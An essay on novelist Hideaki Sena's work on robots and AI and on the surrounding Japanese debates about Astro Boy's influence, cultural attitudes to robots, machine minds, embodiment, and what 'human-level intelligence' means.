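# Hideaki Sena on whether robots and AI can have minds and live alongside people

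## From novelist to writer on robots: Japan's humanoid boom, 2000 to 2003

Hideaki Sena is a Japanese novelist and pharmacologist who has written fiction and non-fiction about robots and artificial intelligence since about 2000. He was born in Shizuoka in 1968 and publishes under a pen name; his real surname is Suzuki. He was still a graduate student at Tohoku University when he wrote *Parasite Eve* (1995), a horror novel about mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. The book won a prize and led to a film and a popular video game. *Brain Valley* (1997) won the Nihon SF Taisho, a Japanese science fiction award. He then turned to robots with the non-fiction book *Robot 21st Century* (2001) and the story collection *Tomorrow's Robots* (2002), which his publisher reissued in 2005 as *Hal*.

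Four terms recur in the debates Sena was joining. A humanoid robot has a roughly human body, usually with a head, arms and legs. Embodiment is the idea that intelligence depends on having a body that senses and acts in the world. Machine consciousness is the possibility that a machine has experiences of its own, as distinct from behaving intelligently. Coexistence means people and robots sharing homes, workplaces and public life over the long term.

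### Robots on show and a fictional birthday

Sena's two robot books came out during Japan's humanoid robot boom. *Robot Pals* (2001), published early that year on Web Japan, an English-language site about Japan, presented robots as an old science fiction dream come true. Large companies built the robots that drew public attention. Honda's ASIMO walked upright and climbed stairs, and Sony's SDR-4X danced and sang. Both made headlines at Robodex 2002, a robot exhibition founded by Toshitada Doi, a senior managing director at Sony. In Reuters' *World's Most Advanced Robots Participate in Cyborg Rave* (2003), Doi said he hoped more intelligent robots would give people joy and become good partners for them.

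The next Robodex ran in Yokohama from 4 to 6 April 2003, and the dates mattered. Monday 7 April was the birthday of Astro Boy, the robot child whom the manga artist Osamu Tezuka had created in the early 1950s under the name Tetsuwan Atomu. In the story a scientist builds Atomu to replace a dead son, finds that a robot cannot replace him and sells him to a circus. The kindly Professor Ochanomizu later takes him under his care. Tezuka had set the birth half a century ahead, and now the calendar had caught up. At the exhibition, real industrial robots stood around a figure of Astro Boy and acted out the moment of his birth, as Web Japan's *Happy Birthday Astro Boy!* (2003) reported. At Takadanobaba, the Tokyo district where the manga places his birth, the railway station played his theme tune whenever a train left. The city of Niiza went further and planned to register him as a resident, with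 his manga guardian Ochanomizu as head of the household, according to Alexander (2003), in *Astro Boy A Japanese Citizen?*

A new television series began the same month, and its director, Kazuya Konaka, said its theme was people's trouble deciding how to treat a robot with a heart. According to the same Web Japan article, nobody had yet built such a robot.

Expectations for the real machines were still high. The government hoped that full-fledged humanoids would be common in middle-class homes by 2010, according to MIT Technology Review's *Humanoids for the Home* (2004). Mitsubishi Heavy Industries brought a household companion robot called Wakamaru to Robodex 2003, but its spokesman Nagashima was more cautious. He told Tokyo Reporter (2003) that an Astro Boy might exist in 50 or 100 years, but that he was not sure.

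Some people in robotics saw a crisis. In *History, Philosophy and Sociology of Robotics*, a paper for a robotics conference in 2000, Hirohiko Arai described large firms abandoning unprofitable robot businesses one after another since Japan's bubble economy collapsed. Meanwhile, academic research was flourishing, and humanoids and pet robots were attracting press attention. By his account, the boom had produced research and publicity but little new industry.

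### What Astro Boy gave the engineers

Sena became involved in robotics partly because engineers invited him. The Robotics Society of Japan had him give a special lecture for its 20th anniversary, and its journal printed the lecture as *SF and Robotics* (2003). A professional society does not usually ask a novelist to lecture on its own subject, but Japanese roboticists had been arguing for years about how much they owed to stories.

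The best-known case is Honda. Masato Hirose, who led the development of ASIMO, recalled that in 1986 the company's president ordered his engineers to "Build an Astro Boy!" The complete manga stood on a shelf in the laboratory as inspiration, not as a blueprint. Cosima Wagner collects this and many similar statements in *Der Astro Boy-Diskurs*, a study of the character's role in Japanese robotics. Some researchers credit an "Astro Boy effect" with drawing unusually many Japanese scientists into the field. The roboticist Toshio Fukuda valued the manga for interesting students in robotics, and he published an introduction to the subject built around it in time for Astro Boy's birthday.

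In March 1986, the year of Honda's order, the journal that later printed Sena's lecture published a discussion between Tezuka and six robotics researchers. They repeatedly stressed his influence on their work, but he declined the credit each time. He thought they were really driven by the human wish to make a likeness of oneself. Elsewhere he explained that his view of technology was much darker than his readers supposed, and that he had meant the robots as a parable about people who suffer discrimination because they look or think differently. Publishers and readers had pressed him for a hopeful message about science, and he came to call the optimistic reading of Astro Boy a nuisance. Wagner concludes that readers in a defeated country, eager to rebuild through science, put their own optimism into the character.

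If she is right, Astro Boy gave engineers a goal, less definite than a design, that a company president could state in one short sentence and that the public already understood. It is harder to say how much anyone's career was due to him, because the evidence is mostly men's memories of their childhoods, often from books or interviews about Astro Boy. *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) reports, based on interviews, that some Japanese researchers doubted such stories when they heard them from colleagues.

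Not every roboticist thought the dream was good for the field. Yoji Umetani (2000), in *Why Robotics Entertains us Insatiably?*, compared loving robotics to loving Astro Boy. He wrote that both are dreams, and that researchers can study whatever they like because a dream need not make money. He concluded, deadpan, that industry and academia would never be reconciled and that the Robotics Society belonged under the government's Agency for Cultural Affairs. A few years later he complained that researchers put on shows with their few presentable robots, much as showmen of the Edo period (1603 to 1868) had displayed clockwork dolls. Arai (2008), in *学術的ロボット研究の問題点について* (On the Problems of Academic Robot Research), told his audience that in more than twenty years of research, none of his own technology had gone into practical use.

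Shigeo Hirose of the Tokyo Institute of Technology, who was not involved in Honda's project, objected to giving robots a human shape. He observed that inventors often begin by copying nature, then move away from the copy as they pursue function. Carriages started from the horse and ended as four-wheeled cars, and aircraft started from birds and ended with fixed wings and propellers. Defining a robot partly by its human form, as a dictionary might, therefore keeps the technology at the copying stage. In *ロボットとは何か* (What Is a Robot?), Hirose proposed defining robots instead as future machines with the functions of living things, whatever they look like. His argument is a reason not to build humanoids for their usefulness. It has less force against a researcher who builds one to understand people, which Fukuda saw as the deeper purpose of robotics, because that researcher is deliberately seeking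 the likeness.

### Are Japanese people unusually fond of robots?

Many accounts of the boom went quickly from Astro Boy to claims about the Japanese national character. Takahashi (2003), in an editorial for the Japanese research institute ATR, wrote that most Japanese people have positive feelings toward humanoid robots because they have Atom (Astro Boy) in mind. An essay from Meiji University recalls an older version, in which Japanese factory workers named their robots after pop singers and commentators took this as a sign of natural harmony between people and machines. The claim still circulates. Keio University's *I want people to pioneer research*, a profile of the AI researcher Hirotaka Osawa, calls the Japanese affinity for communication robots distinctive.

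Surveys give it little support. MacDorman and his co-authors describe one by Bartneck and colleagues (2007), who asked people from China, Germany, Japan, Mexico, the Netherlands and the United States about their negative attitudes toward interacting with robots, robots' influence on society, and the emotions that arise in dealing with them. The Americans were the most positive about interaction and the Mexicans the most negative. The Japanese worried about robots' effect on society, and particularly about the emotional side of dealing with them. Bartneck's team suggested that people who see more of real robots also know more about their shortcomings. The sample was weak, though, because the researchers recruited from groups with special interests, such as members of online robot forums, and robot enthusiasts in one country may not resemble those in another.

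MacDorman and colleagues tried to get around a different weakness of questionnaires, that people may report what they think they ought to feel. They emailed random samples of faculty at Indiana University in the United States and Osaka University in Japan, and 731 people completed at least one part of the study. Besides answering questions, participants took two implicit association tests, which involve sorting pictures and words as fast as possible with two keys. In one round, robots share a key with pleasant words and humans share the other with unpleasant words; in another, the pairing is reversed. Someone who sorts faster when humans share a key with pleasant words associates those two more strongly. The second test replaced the words with silhouettes of weapons and harmless objects. The score, D, expresses the difference in speed between the two pairings, with zero meaning no difference.

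The Japanese group was 95% male and the American group about half, so the fairest comparison is between the men.

| Average among male faculty | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Index of experiences with robots | 11.8 | 7.0 |
| Preference, from −3 (people) to +3 (robots) | −1.76 | −2.23 |
| Warmth toward robots, from −5 to +5 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Warmth toward people, from −5 to +5 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
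| Pleasantness test, D (negative favours humans) | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Weapons test, D (positive links robots to weapons) | 0.15 | 0.23 |

The Japanese men had far more experience with robots. They were also about half a point warmer toward them, but they still preferred people by a wide margin, and the two groups had identical results on the pleasantness test. Both groups associated weapons more with robots than with humans, the Americans somewhat more strongly. MacDorman and his co-authors judged the differences too small to make Japan a robot-loving society. That seems right, although the self-reports still showed a modest difference in the expected direction.

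Across both countries, people who were not at all familiar with robots felt warmer toward them (1.53) than people with some familiarity (0.45). The researchers suggest that the first group was picturing robots from popular culture, while the second was thinking of programmable laboratory equipment. If so, a person could be very fond of Astro Boy and indifferent to real robots.

Professors at two universities do not represent two nations, and Osaka was an unusual place to ask because the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro built his famous androids there. The association tests can also pick up ideas that people absorb from their culture without agreeing with them. They measure attitudes to robots only relative to humans, so they don't show whether someone likes robots in absolute terms. Few other studies have used them. As late as 2022, Diana, Kawahara and colleagues described the literature on cultural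 differences as confused and almost wholly dependent on questionnaires, in *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*.

Economics and policy explain much of why Japan has so many robots, if fondness for them does not. By 2000 Japan had ten times as many industrial robots per head as the United States. Japanese companies that automated tended to retrain workers where American firms would dismiss them, so Japanese workers had less reason to fear the machines. The government, facing an ageing population and reluctant to bring in foreign labour, saw robots as a source of care. MacDorman's team also cites a suggestion by the researcher Sara Kiesler that the process reinforces itself, because once a country has trained many robotics engineers for its factories, they look for new uses for their skills.

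Culture may still matter because people appeal to it. Japanese roboticists often told MacDorman's team that Shinto animism, the belief that spirits can inhabit objects, explained the country's acceptance of robots, yet none admitted to believing in it themselves. Šabanović (2014), in *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'*, examined projects including the robot seal PARO and the humanoid HRP-2, and found that researchers invoked culture to ground their work and help the public accept it. On this view, the robotics field helped create the idea that Japanese people love robots.

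Sena's writing about robots during the boom does not show where he stood in this dispute. In *なぜミクロスはスネ夫並みの知能なのか* (Why Is Mikros Only as Intelligent as Suneo?), where he later described his interests to AI researchers, Sena (2011) listed intelligence, the body, society and creativity among his themes, but neither made nor rejected the claim that Japanese people have a special affinity for robots.

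### Robots in Japanese life by 2025 and 2026

The vision of a humanoid in every middle-class home had not come true by 2010. The government's current Moonshot research programme aims to develop robots that live and learn alongside people by 2050. Other kinds of robot are already familiar enough that Keio University, in a 2026 profile of Osawa, could ask readers whether they had ever felt like saying "Good job!" to the machine that brings dishes to the table in a restaurant.

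The robots that people treat as family at home are mostly small companions. *Living with Robots, Life with Robots* (Gray, 2026), a Stanford master's thesis based on fieldwork in Japan, lists Sony's robot dog Aibo, Sharp's phone-robot RoBoHoN, and LOVOT, which its makers designed purely for emotional attachment. Some owners have looked after their Aibo for over twenty years. Some homes also have the humanoid Pepper. Taking such a robot out of the house is still uncommon, and owners worry that a café will turn them away or that other customers will complain.

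Tomomi Ota, who has lived with a Pepper since 2014, founded a project called Robot Friendly to deal with this. Since 2020 it has certified shops, cafés and hotels that admit robots, and these businesses display a blue sticker in the window. Owners who serve as ambassadors recruit more businesses, and in some places whole neighbourhoods take part. The project is good evidence that some Japanese people want to share public life with robots. It is also evidence against claims of a natural harmony between Japanese people and robots, because nobody would need the sticker if owners could be sure their robots were welcome. Gray studied people who had already chosen to live or work with robots, so their attachment does not show how Japanese people in general feel.

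One of them, a retired man in Tokyo, took in a LOVOT named SAKURA during the isolation of the COVID years. He had doubted that he could keep loving a robot, but four years later he could not imagine life without her. When Gray asked whether SAKURA had a heart, he answered "I feel it" and added that it was a heart made by a computer.

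## Can a robot have a mind? Essays and explanations, 2004 to 2009

In the 2000s, Japanese philosophers and roboticists were arguing about whether a machine could have a mind or people only read one into it. Sena published several books about robots during this debate. *Robot Opera* (2004) is an anthology of robot fiction and culture. The novel *Descartes's Locked Room* followed in 2005 and the story collection *The Ninth Day* in 2006. In 2008 the academic publisher Keiso Shobo published *Hideaki Sena's Essays on Robots*.

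The titles show a lasting interest but not what Sena concluded. He listed intelligence and the body side by side among the themes in his 2011 abstract, which is a small clue to his view. He presumably thought the two were connected, but he did not claim there that intelligence requires a body, and he did not mention consciousness. Other people in Japan were more explicit. Their arguments show what was in dispute while he was writing, but he may not have shared them.

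The title of *Descartes's Locked Room* recalls an old version of the dispute. René Descartes argued in 1637 that a machine might utter words but could never arrange them to answer whatever people said to it. He added that a machine might do some things better than people but would still fail at others, because each of its parts would suit only one kind of situation, whereas people can apply reason to any. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test of the ability to converse, which Descartes had ruled out for machines. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine without seeing either, and tries to tell which is which. The machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell them apart.

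Turing intended the typing in his test to keep the body out of sight. Hiroshi Ishiguro, who has built lifelike androids for more than twenty years, some of them copies of himself, objects to this. In Nautilus' *How Human Is Human?* (2026), he calls the test meaningless and says that humans cannot be reduced to a text conversation. Apart from his objection, the test measures how well a machine converses, and a machine could pass it without feeling anything.

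### Shibata's case for robot minds

The philosopher Masayoshi Shibata gave a public lecture in Kanazawa on 2 February 2002 titled *ロボットに心はもてるか* (Can a Robot Have a Mind?), and his answer was yes. He started from physicalism, the view that the world contains only physical things. If that is right, a human mind is something physical parts do when arranged in a certain way, and other parts might do it too. The alternative, he said, was to believe in a mysterious floating thing that interferes with matter. He enjoyed ghost stories on television but could not take them seriously as an account of the world.

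He then turned to the objection most people have, that a robot might respond to everything around it without feeling any of it. Machines grade peaches by sweetness faster than people can, and nobody thinks the sensor tastes anything. Shibata answered by asking how we know that other people feel. If a surgeon ran a nerve from someone else's bad tooth into your brain, you would feel pain when the tooth got worse, but the pain would be yours, and you still could not compare it with theirs.

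He sometimes held up a white object in class and insisted that it was red. When students offered to measure the wavelength of the light, he accepted their measurements and replied that this was the wavelength at which he saw red. The sharper students said that he had learned the wrong word for the colour. Even that does not settle the matter, because two people looking at the same piece of chalk could have quite different sensations and never discover this by talking, if each had called their own sensation "white" since childhood.

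Shibata thought this left two options. One is solipsism, the belief that only I have experiences, which he considered consistent but impossible to hold seriously. The other is to stop demanding proof from the inside that others have experiences, in which case the same standard applies to the *Star Wars* robot C-3PO and the person next to you.

Brain science does not get around this, he argued, because researchers can only learn which brain states go with pain by first asking people whether it hurts. He imagined that medicine had identified 47 brain states as pain and considered the list complete. Then a patient comes in with a throbbing headache, is not lying, and has none of the 47. A doctor would be wrong to send the patient home as mistaken, so medicine would have to add a 48th. Once we admit that a new kind of brain state can be pain, he saw no good place to stop. We would probably credit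 aliens with minds even if their brains were unlike ours, and a robot's circuits could be one more material in which a mind can occur. Philosophers call this multiple realisability, the idea that the same mental state can occur in physically different things.

The argument works well against the claim that only human brains could feel, but it is a much weaker reason to believe that a particular robot does. We trust the patient with the 48th pain because she is a human being who has had ordinary headaches and knows what the word means. A robot that complains of a headache doesn't have that background. In 2002 a robot that spontaneously reported a headache would have been startling. A language model can now easily produce the same report because it has learned from a huge amount of human writing about headaches, so the report is weak evidence that it feels anything. The 2022 claim that LaMDA,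 a Google chatbot with no body, was conscious has this problem. Morioka (2023) discusses that claim together with Descartes in *Artificial Intelligence, Robots, and Philosophy*.

There is also a middle position between solipsism and treating C-3PO as an equal. I can infer that my neighbour feels pain because she has a body, a nervous system and an evolutionary history like mine. The inference is weaker for an octopus and weaker still for a robot, but it never requires access to another's experience from the inside. Shibata wanted only to bring robots level with other people on this one point, and he told his audience that he was asking them to accept one of his principles, that identical physical states produce identical sensations, as a premise.

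### Knowing what to ignore

The other half of the lecture dealt with the frame problem, the difficulty of getting a machine to work out which facts matter to what it is doing. Shibata gave the example of a household robot sent to the supermarket for ice cream. A twelve-year-old would know when to give up, but the robot is still looking hours later, after the situation has become absurd.

Programmers could write a rule for each exception, such as coming home if the shop is shut, but those exceptions have exceptions of their own. Whether the robot stores them all or works them out as it goes, the data or the calculations grow out of control.

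To show why cleverer rules do not help, he retold a story by the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot needs a battery that sits in a room, on a wagon that also holds a time bomb. The first robot pulls the wagon out and the bomb comes too, because the robot has not calculated the side effects of its action. Its designers build a second robot that does calculate them. It proves that the wheels will turn and that the walls will stay the same colour, and it is on roughly its 665th such proof when the bomb goes off. The third robot can sort relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it just stands there. When the designers shout at it to hurry, it answers that it is busy ignoring the irrelevant ones, and the bomb goes off again.

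Chess programs avoid all this because nothing outside the game matters. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, never had to deal with a cat running across the board or a mother announcing bedtime. People do, and they manage by using rules with an unspoken condition, "other things being equal". A programmer who wanted to give a robot the same condition would have to list those other things, which nobody can do in advance.

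Shibata saw two ways forward, emotion and connectionism. He suggested that emotions evolved to roughly balance speed and accuracy without long calculation. An animal that sees something move in the grass may be eaten if it waits for more data before deciding whether it is a tiger. He admitted, to laughter, that giving a robot emotions was itself the problem. Connectionism uses networks of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that learn from examples instead of following written rules, which may not cover every case. If a photograph of a face differs slightly from the ones a network trained on, its output also shifts slightly, and the network does not break down.

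His hopes for neural networks have held up well. Large language models are neural networks that learned everyday knowledge through training, without a list of what to ignore on a trip to the shops, and engineers did not have to solve the problem of emotion first. According to a book notice in Bulletin JASA (2026), a Japanese trade magazine for embedded systems, these models contain a fair amount of human common sense, which robots can use to recognise things and plan tasks on their own. The book's examples still come from research and simulation, so a robot that can be trusted with such an errand is some way off.

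### Does intelligence need a body?

Shibata hardly mentioned arms or legs in discussing all this, but roboticists tended to think the body mattered more. In June 2006 Keio University's magazine *Mita Hyoron* printed a discussion among four of them, *人と共存するロボットを目指して* (Toward Robots That Coexist with People). One was Hajime Asama of the University of Tokyo, whose project rested on the idea that animals adapt to their surroundings by moving through them. He said that just sitting still produces no intelligent function. Brain research had begun to suggest to him that much adaptive behaviour starts with the body's senses rather than with a command from the higher brain.

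Takashi Maeno of Keio gave an example from his work on touch. When you pick something up, you consciously feel whether it is smooth or rough. You also adjust your grip, without noticing, so that it does not slip. Kazuo Yoshida, who chaired the discussion, thought that Western researchers had concentrated on the conscious part and neglected the unconscious part. He believed a safe robot should be able to move before it has clearly identified a danger, as animals do.

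Rodney Brooks, an Australian roboticist who made his career at MIT, had built machines on a similar principle. In an essay on the philosophy of robots and AI, Makoto Nakada (2014) explains that a classical AI program calculates the best action from a symbolic description of the world, while Brooks's robots respond directly to their surroundings, on the principle that the world is its own best model. This also avoids much of the frame problem, because the robots have no stored list of facts to search.

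The claim that intelligence needs a body is easily confused with the claim that experience needs one. AI models without bodies now provide a direct test of the first claim. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal level on the problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, by writing out proofs in ordinary language. Models have since solved open research problems in mathematics. Asama's remark about sitting still is therefore false if it applies to intelligence in general.

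A defender of embodiment can still argue that success in mathematics does not show that a machine could catch a falling cup, because mathematics, like chess, involves no unexpected physical events. This narrower claim is fair, but it gives up the general one. It may be all that Asama meant, since he was talking about adaptive behaviour in animals.

A better reply is that these models got their intelligence from people with bodies. They learned from the writing of people who had counted on their fingers, carried things and bumped into furniture, and mathematics may have grown out of such experience. This explains how a machine without a body can reason so well, while bodies still matter to the origin of reasoning. But it also means that the machine does not need a body of its own to reason now. Neither reply is Sena's, and his 2011 abstract only pairs intelligence with the body.

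### Does experience need a body?

Proofs cannot settle whether a machine feels anything, but Maeno's theory made the question look more manageable. According to Maeno (2005), in *How to Make a Conscious Robot*, the unconscious mind is a network of many separate subsystems, where thinking, feeling and willing probably take place. The conscious system then monitors the results, experiences them, forms a model of them and stores them in memory.

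He concluded from this in the *Mita Hyoron* discussion that people and robots are much the same. Even our intentions, he said, arise from unconscious processes, and we only feel as if we had decided. He called this view close to nihilism and compared it to the thought of the Buddha and the Taoists.

If consciousness does as little as Maeno believed, an engineer has less to build, and the outline doesn't require arms or legs. A program on a server could monitor and remember its own activity. But many ordinary programs already keep such records, and hardly anyone thinks they have experiences. Maeno lists experiencing alongside monitoring and memory, so he assumes the part that most needs explaining.

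Yoji Yamada, a safety researcher who also took part in the discussion, drew a distinction that gives more support to the case for embodiment. He separated what we take in through the senses from feelings such as hunger, which come from inside and relate to staying alive. One could argue from this that only creatures with something at stake have experiences. On that view, a robot would need a body that has to keep itself alive. A humanoid shape would not help, because a humanoid robot with a low battery has no more at stake than a chatbot does.

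Shibata had already addressed this when an audience member asked him about brain research and emotion. He agreed that human emotions depend on chemistry and that the robots of the day had no place for it. But he thought engineers could find out what sadness does for a person and give a robot something that did the same job by other means. The disagreement is over whether feeling depends on the job or on the material that does it. This is hard to settle because, as his own argument about toothache shows, nobody could check from the inside whether a robot with a perfectly working substitute for sadness felt sad. The advances that refuted the general claim about intelligence have therefore not refuted the claim that experience needs a living body, though nobody has shown that claim to be true.

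### In the robot, or between robot and person?

Some writers doubted that the inside of the robot was the right place to look. Asama said that Eastern culture emphasises relations between things, while Western culture emphasises the things themselves, and that a robot's value therefore depends on the setting it shares with people. The cultural contrast is very broad, and surveys of attitudes to robots give reason to be wary of it. But the point about value is sensible for service robots, since a robot that brings tea, for example, is useful only to someone who wants tea.

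Nakada went further and described a handshaking robot from 2006 work by Hashimoto and others. Its artificial neural oscillators generate a rhythm and adjust it to an outside one, so the robot and the human settle into a common movement without either simply following the other. In his view, this happens neither inside the robot nor outside it but between the two. He also pointed out that people get drawn into interacting with a robot even though they know it is one, as elderly people do with the robot seal PARO.

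The handshake is a good example of behaviour that nobody could explain by studying the robot alone, but that does not make it an example of a mind. Two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam will also synchronise, and we do not think this creates anything mental between them.

In the *Mita Hyoron* discussion, Yoshida described an experiment by Keio's president, Yuichiro Anzai. A robot came into a classroom, announced that the room was available only until five o'clock, and asked everyone to leave. Some students ignored it because it was only a robot. Others left because they assumed the university had sent it to enforce a rule. Yoshida took this to show that people differ in whether they think about the people or institution behind a machine.

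The idea of a mind "between" robot and person explains why someone comes to care for a machine better than it explains whether the machine feels anything. If a robot's mind existed only in its relationship with a person, it would presumably stop whenever that person left the room. We don't believe this about each other, since a friend's headache doesn't stop when we go home. People may have to decide how to live with robots long before anyone can answer whether robots feel anything. Shibata was working on that practical question by 2019, when he described his research as a philosophical study of how humans and robots can share a society.

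## Writing for teenagers and speaking to AI researchers, 2010 to today

In February 2011 Sena published a novel based on *Nobita and the Steel Troops*, a robot story that many Japanese readers first meet as children. The original is a book-length adventure from *Doraemon*, Fujiko F. Fujio's manga about a robot cat from the future who looks after an unlucky schoolboy called Nobita. According to the novel's catalogue entry, Sena had been a big Doraemon fan since childhood. Another fan, the novelist Mizuki Tsujimura, wrote an introductory piece. The entry also describes the book as nostalgic, so the publisher, Shogakukan, probably hoped to reach adults who had grown up with the manga as well as younger readers.

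Later that year the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence invited Sena to lecture at its national conference, and he planned to start from an episode in the novel. He wrote the abstract beforehand, so he may have gone further in the talk itself. He promised the audience a relaxed hour, but he wanted to ask them a serious question about their field: what are people imagining when they talk about human-level intelligence?

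### As intelligent as whom?

Suneo, one of Nobita's friends, is a rich show-off who usually sides with the local bully. He owns a humanoid hobby robot called Mikros, to which Doraemon gives artificial intelligence. Mikros then has the intelligence of a human in the manga, but the 1986 film changes this to the intelligence of Suneo. Sena thought this small change could be important for anyone writing advanced science fiction about AI. He wanted to ask what the idea of human-level intelligence makes possible and where its limits are.

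The film's line may just be a joke at Suneo's expense, but it is more specific than the manga's phrase "human-level," which compares a machine with people in general and doesn't say which person or which ability. A chess program called Mac Hack beat the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an amateur player, in 1967, and Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Chess programs could be said to have reached human level in either year, or at any time in between, depending on the person chosen for comparison.

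The choice of ability matters just as much. According to a 2016 essay in FIELDPLUS, a magazine from Tokyo University of Foreign Studies, calculators have already overtaken us if intelligence means adding and subtracting, but machines will not catch up for a long time if it means letting the imagination roam. The standard also changes as people get used to machines. In the early twentieth century, Americans called vending machines and aircraft autopilots "robots" or "mechanical men", but hardly anyone now thinks of a vending machine that way. The essay's main example is a series of matches between professional shogi players and computer programs from 2011 to 2015, which the press reported as a shock because machines had beaten people at something intellectual. One of the essay's headings is the question of whether the software feels no fear. A player's nerves affect the result of a match,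 but most people don't have nerves in mind when they talk about human-level play.

Naming Suneo specifies a person but not an ability, so Mikros could match him at arithmetic and fail completely at flattering a bully. Readers know Suneo well enough to notice the failure, since much of his cleverness goes into impressing his friends and keeping a bully happy. An average human has no particular friends, so nobody can say whether one would boast to them about a new toy. Sena did not give his reasons in the abstract, but this is probably why the film's version interested him as a novelist. A novelist has to decide what a robot does next, and an average gives little help with that.

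The vaguer standard can be useful. A hospital buying a machine needs to know how it compares with doctors in general, and "as clever as Suneo" means nothing to someone who has never read the manga. A sensible compromise is to keep the film's precision but name a group and a task instead of one boy. For example, researchers could report that a program reads a certain kind of scan better than most second-year trainees.

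The same problem comes up with consciousness. Takeshi Kimura, in *想像的表象と技術的現在* (Imaginative Representations and the Technological Present), points out that people usually base their idea of consciousness on adult self-awareness. He thought an infant was a closer comparison for a robot arm that the engineer Hod Lipson presented in 2019. The arm began with no information about its shape or surroundings. It built a model of itself through deep learning, then used the model to learn to pick things up, put them down and write. Lipson's working definition of consciousness is the ability to simulate oneself. Kimura found this useful in a laboratory but worried about what would happen when people applied it to humans and other living things. He added that infants express feelings before they have words. The arm did not learn to do this, so calling it "infant-level" leaves out part of what infants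 do.

Relationships are even harder to measure. Hirotaka Osawa, an AI researcher at Keio University, studies how people and machines understand each other, partly through the cooperative card game Hanabi. Players can see everyone's cards except their own and must give one another hints, so a good player considers why a partner gave a particular hint at that moment. Osawa's team had the AI reason about what it would do in the partner's position. According to Keio University's *Rewriting Unreasonable Reality into "Your Own World"* (2026), the AI achieved results similar to those of people reading each other's intentions. But a Hanabi score is shared by the group, so it doesn't measure any one player's ability. The same player may do well with an old friend and badly with a stranger.

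Osawa has also put a robot in an elementary school library. Children tell it what they thought of a book, and it passes this on to another child. Pupils who did not care for books became interested, and older pupils unexpectedly began teaching younger ones how to use the robot. Osawa thinks a robot that people can help brings out their wish to help and teach. The profile gives no figures, and children may lose interest once a robot is no longer new. If he is right, a machine well short of human level may sometimes be the better companion for a group of children, because a robot that never needed help would leave them with less to do.

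In the same profile he compares the answers of large AI models to the median of their data, and says that in principle they do not give the answer that would make you happy. This recalls the unspecified human in the manga. His "in principle" is too strong, because a language model adapts to what its users say about themselves, and it can write like Suneo if asked. But it needs particulars to work from, so a person who tells it nothing is likely to get generic advice.

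### Can one person design a utopia for robots?

Sena found a second question in the same manga, whether a single human being could design a utopian society for robots. In the story, robots from a distant planet plan to invade Earth and enslave humanity, and they send a robot girl, Riruru, ahead to prepare. Their civilisation began with one scientist who had given up on human beings. He built the first two robots and gave them a competitive instinct, hoping it would lead their descendants to improve their world. Instead, their descendants divided themselves into masters and slaves. When they later freed the slaves, they looked for humans to replace them.

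Nobita's friend Shizuka travels back in time with Riruru and tells the scientist what his robots will do. He begins to rebuild the first pair so that they will care about others, but he is old and ill and collapses before finishing. Riruru completes the work, knowing that it will erase the history that produced her. The invasion never happens, and she disappears.

The first half of this story is a good argument against letting one person design robots alone. The scientist meant well, and many people would defend the instinct he chose, but he could not foresee what a society would make of it over thousands of years. The ending is more awkward, because he corrects his mistake by again rewriting the nature of every future robot on his own judgement, and this time the reader is supposed to approve. He gets a second chance only because someone arrives in a time machine with news of the result.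 Real designers have to find out more slowly, and by then other people are living with what they built. The scientist also doesn't quite succeed alone, since a robot finishes the design.

Sena called this a demanding theme in his abstract but did not answer the question there. Osawa's answer in 2026 was close to no. He said that everyone must now discuss what kind of future is best, and that engineers should not avoid arguments about politics and social design. In his example, an AI could look after an elderly person with dementia during unsettled periods, and family and friends could visit when the person is calm. This might make the visits happier, but it might also conflict with the belief that a society should accept people in their weakened state too, and improving the machine would not settle that disagreement.

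Arisa Ema, who studies science and society at the University of Tokyo, asks young readers a similar question in *Bunshin robot to no Tsukiaikata* (How to Get Along with Avatar Robots) (Ema, 2024): how do they want to live together in society? Ema works with the "pilots" of OriHime, a robot that a person operates from somewhere else. Children don't have to wonder whether there is a mind behind an OriHime, because a person is controlling it. A child who is rude to the robot is being rude to its pilot, so getting along with it is mostly a matter of ordinary manners. Mikros would be harder to deal with because nobody operates it.

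### What researchers get from stories

Sena told the AI society that he would use old and new science fiction about AI to look for the point where researchers' visions of the future meet storytellers' imagination. This gives stories a role beyond promoting science. A story can take a phrase that researchers use without much thought, such as "human-level", and make someone decide what it would mean in a particular case.

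Some researchers also take their goal from stories. Masahiko Osawa, who is not the Osawa of the Hanabi research, wants to build Doraemon. Keio University's *Building a Truly Caring Doraemon Through Japan's World-Leading HAI Technology* traces his path from a doctorate there in 2020 to an associate professorship at Nihon University. In a 2023 interview with the magazine *Ad Studies*, he said that he became interested in technology because he wanted to make Doraemon. According to his mother, he first said the name at the age of two. In his fourth year of school he built a robot at a summer seminar, but he steered it so badly that he kept losing robot fights, so he decided that it should move by itself. The next year his father took him to Tokyo's electronics district and told him that what he had bought was too difficult for him ever to build, and Osawa shut himself in his room until he had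 finished it.

Like the engineers' memories of Astro Boy, this is one man's account of his own childhood, and losing robot fights seems to have interested him in automation as much as the manga did. Doraemon is a peculiar goal for an engineer because he is clumsy and panics easily, though the children love him anyway. To build him, Osawa would have to aim at a particular character, as the film did with Mikros, and a general test of intelligence would not show whether Osawa had succeeded.

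By 2020 some researchers were writing the fiction themselves. For the feature *『AI の遺電子』に学ぶ未来構想術* (2020) (Imagining the Future with *AI no Idenshi*), the journal of Japan's main computing society asked scientists to describe the futures of their own fields as science fiction. The title refers to a recent manga by Kyuri Yamada. The editors said that people who see technology changing society feel both hope and a vague unease, and turn to science fiction when they can no longer picture what comes next. Researchers usually get to make only sober, realistic predictions, and the editors wanted them to speculate a little more freely.

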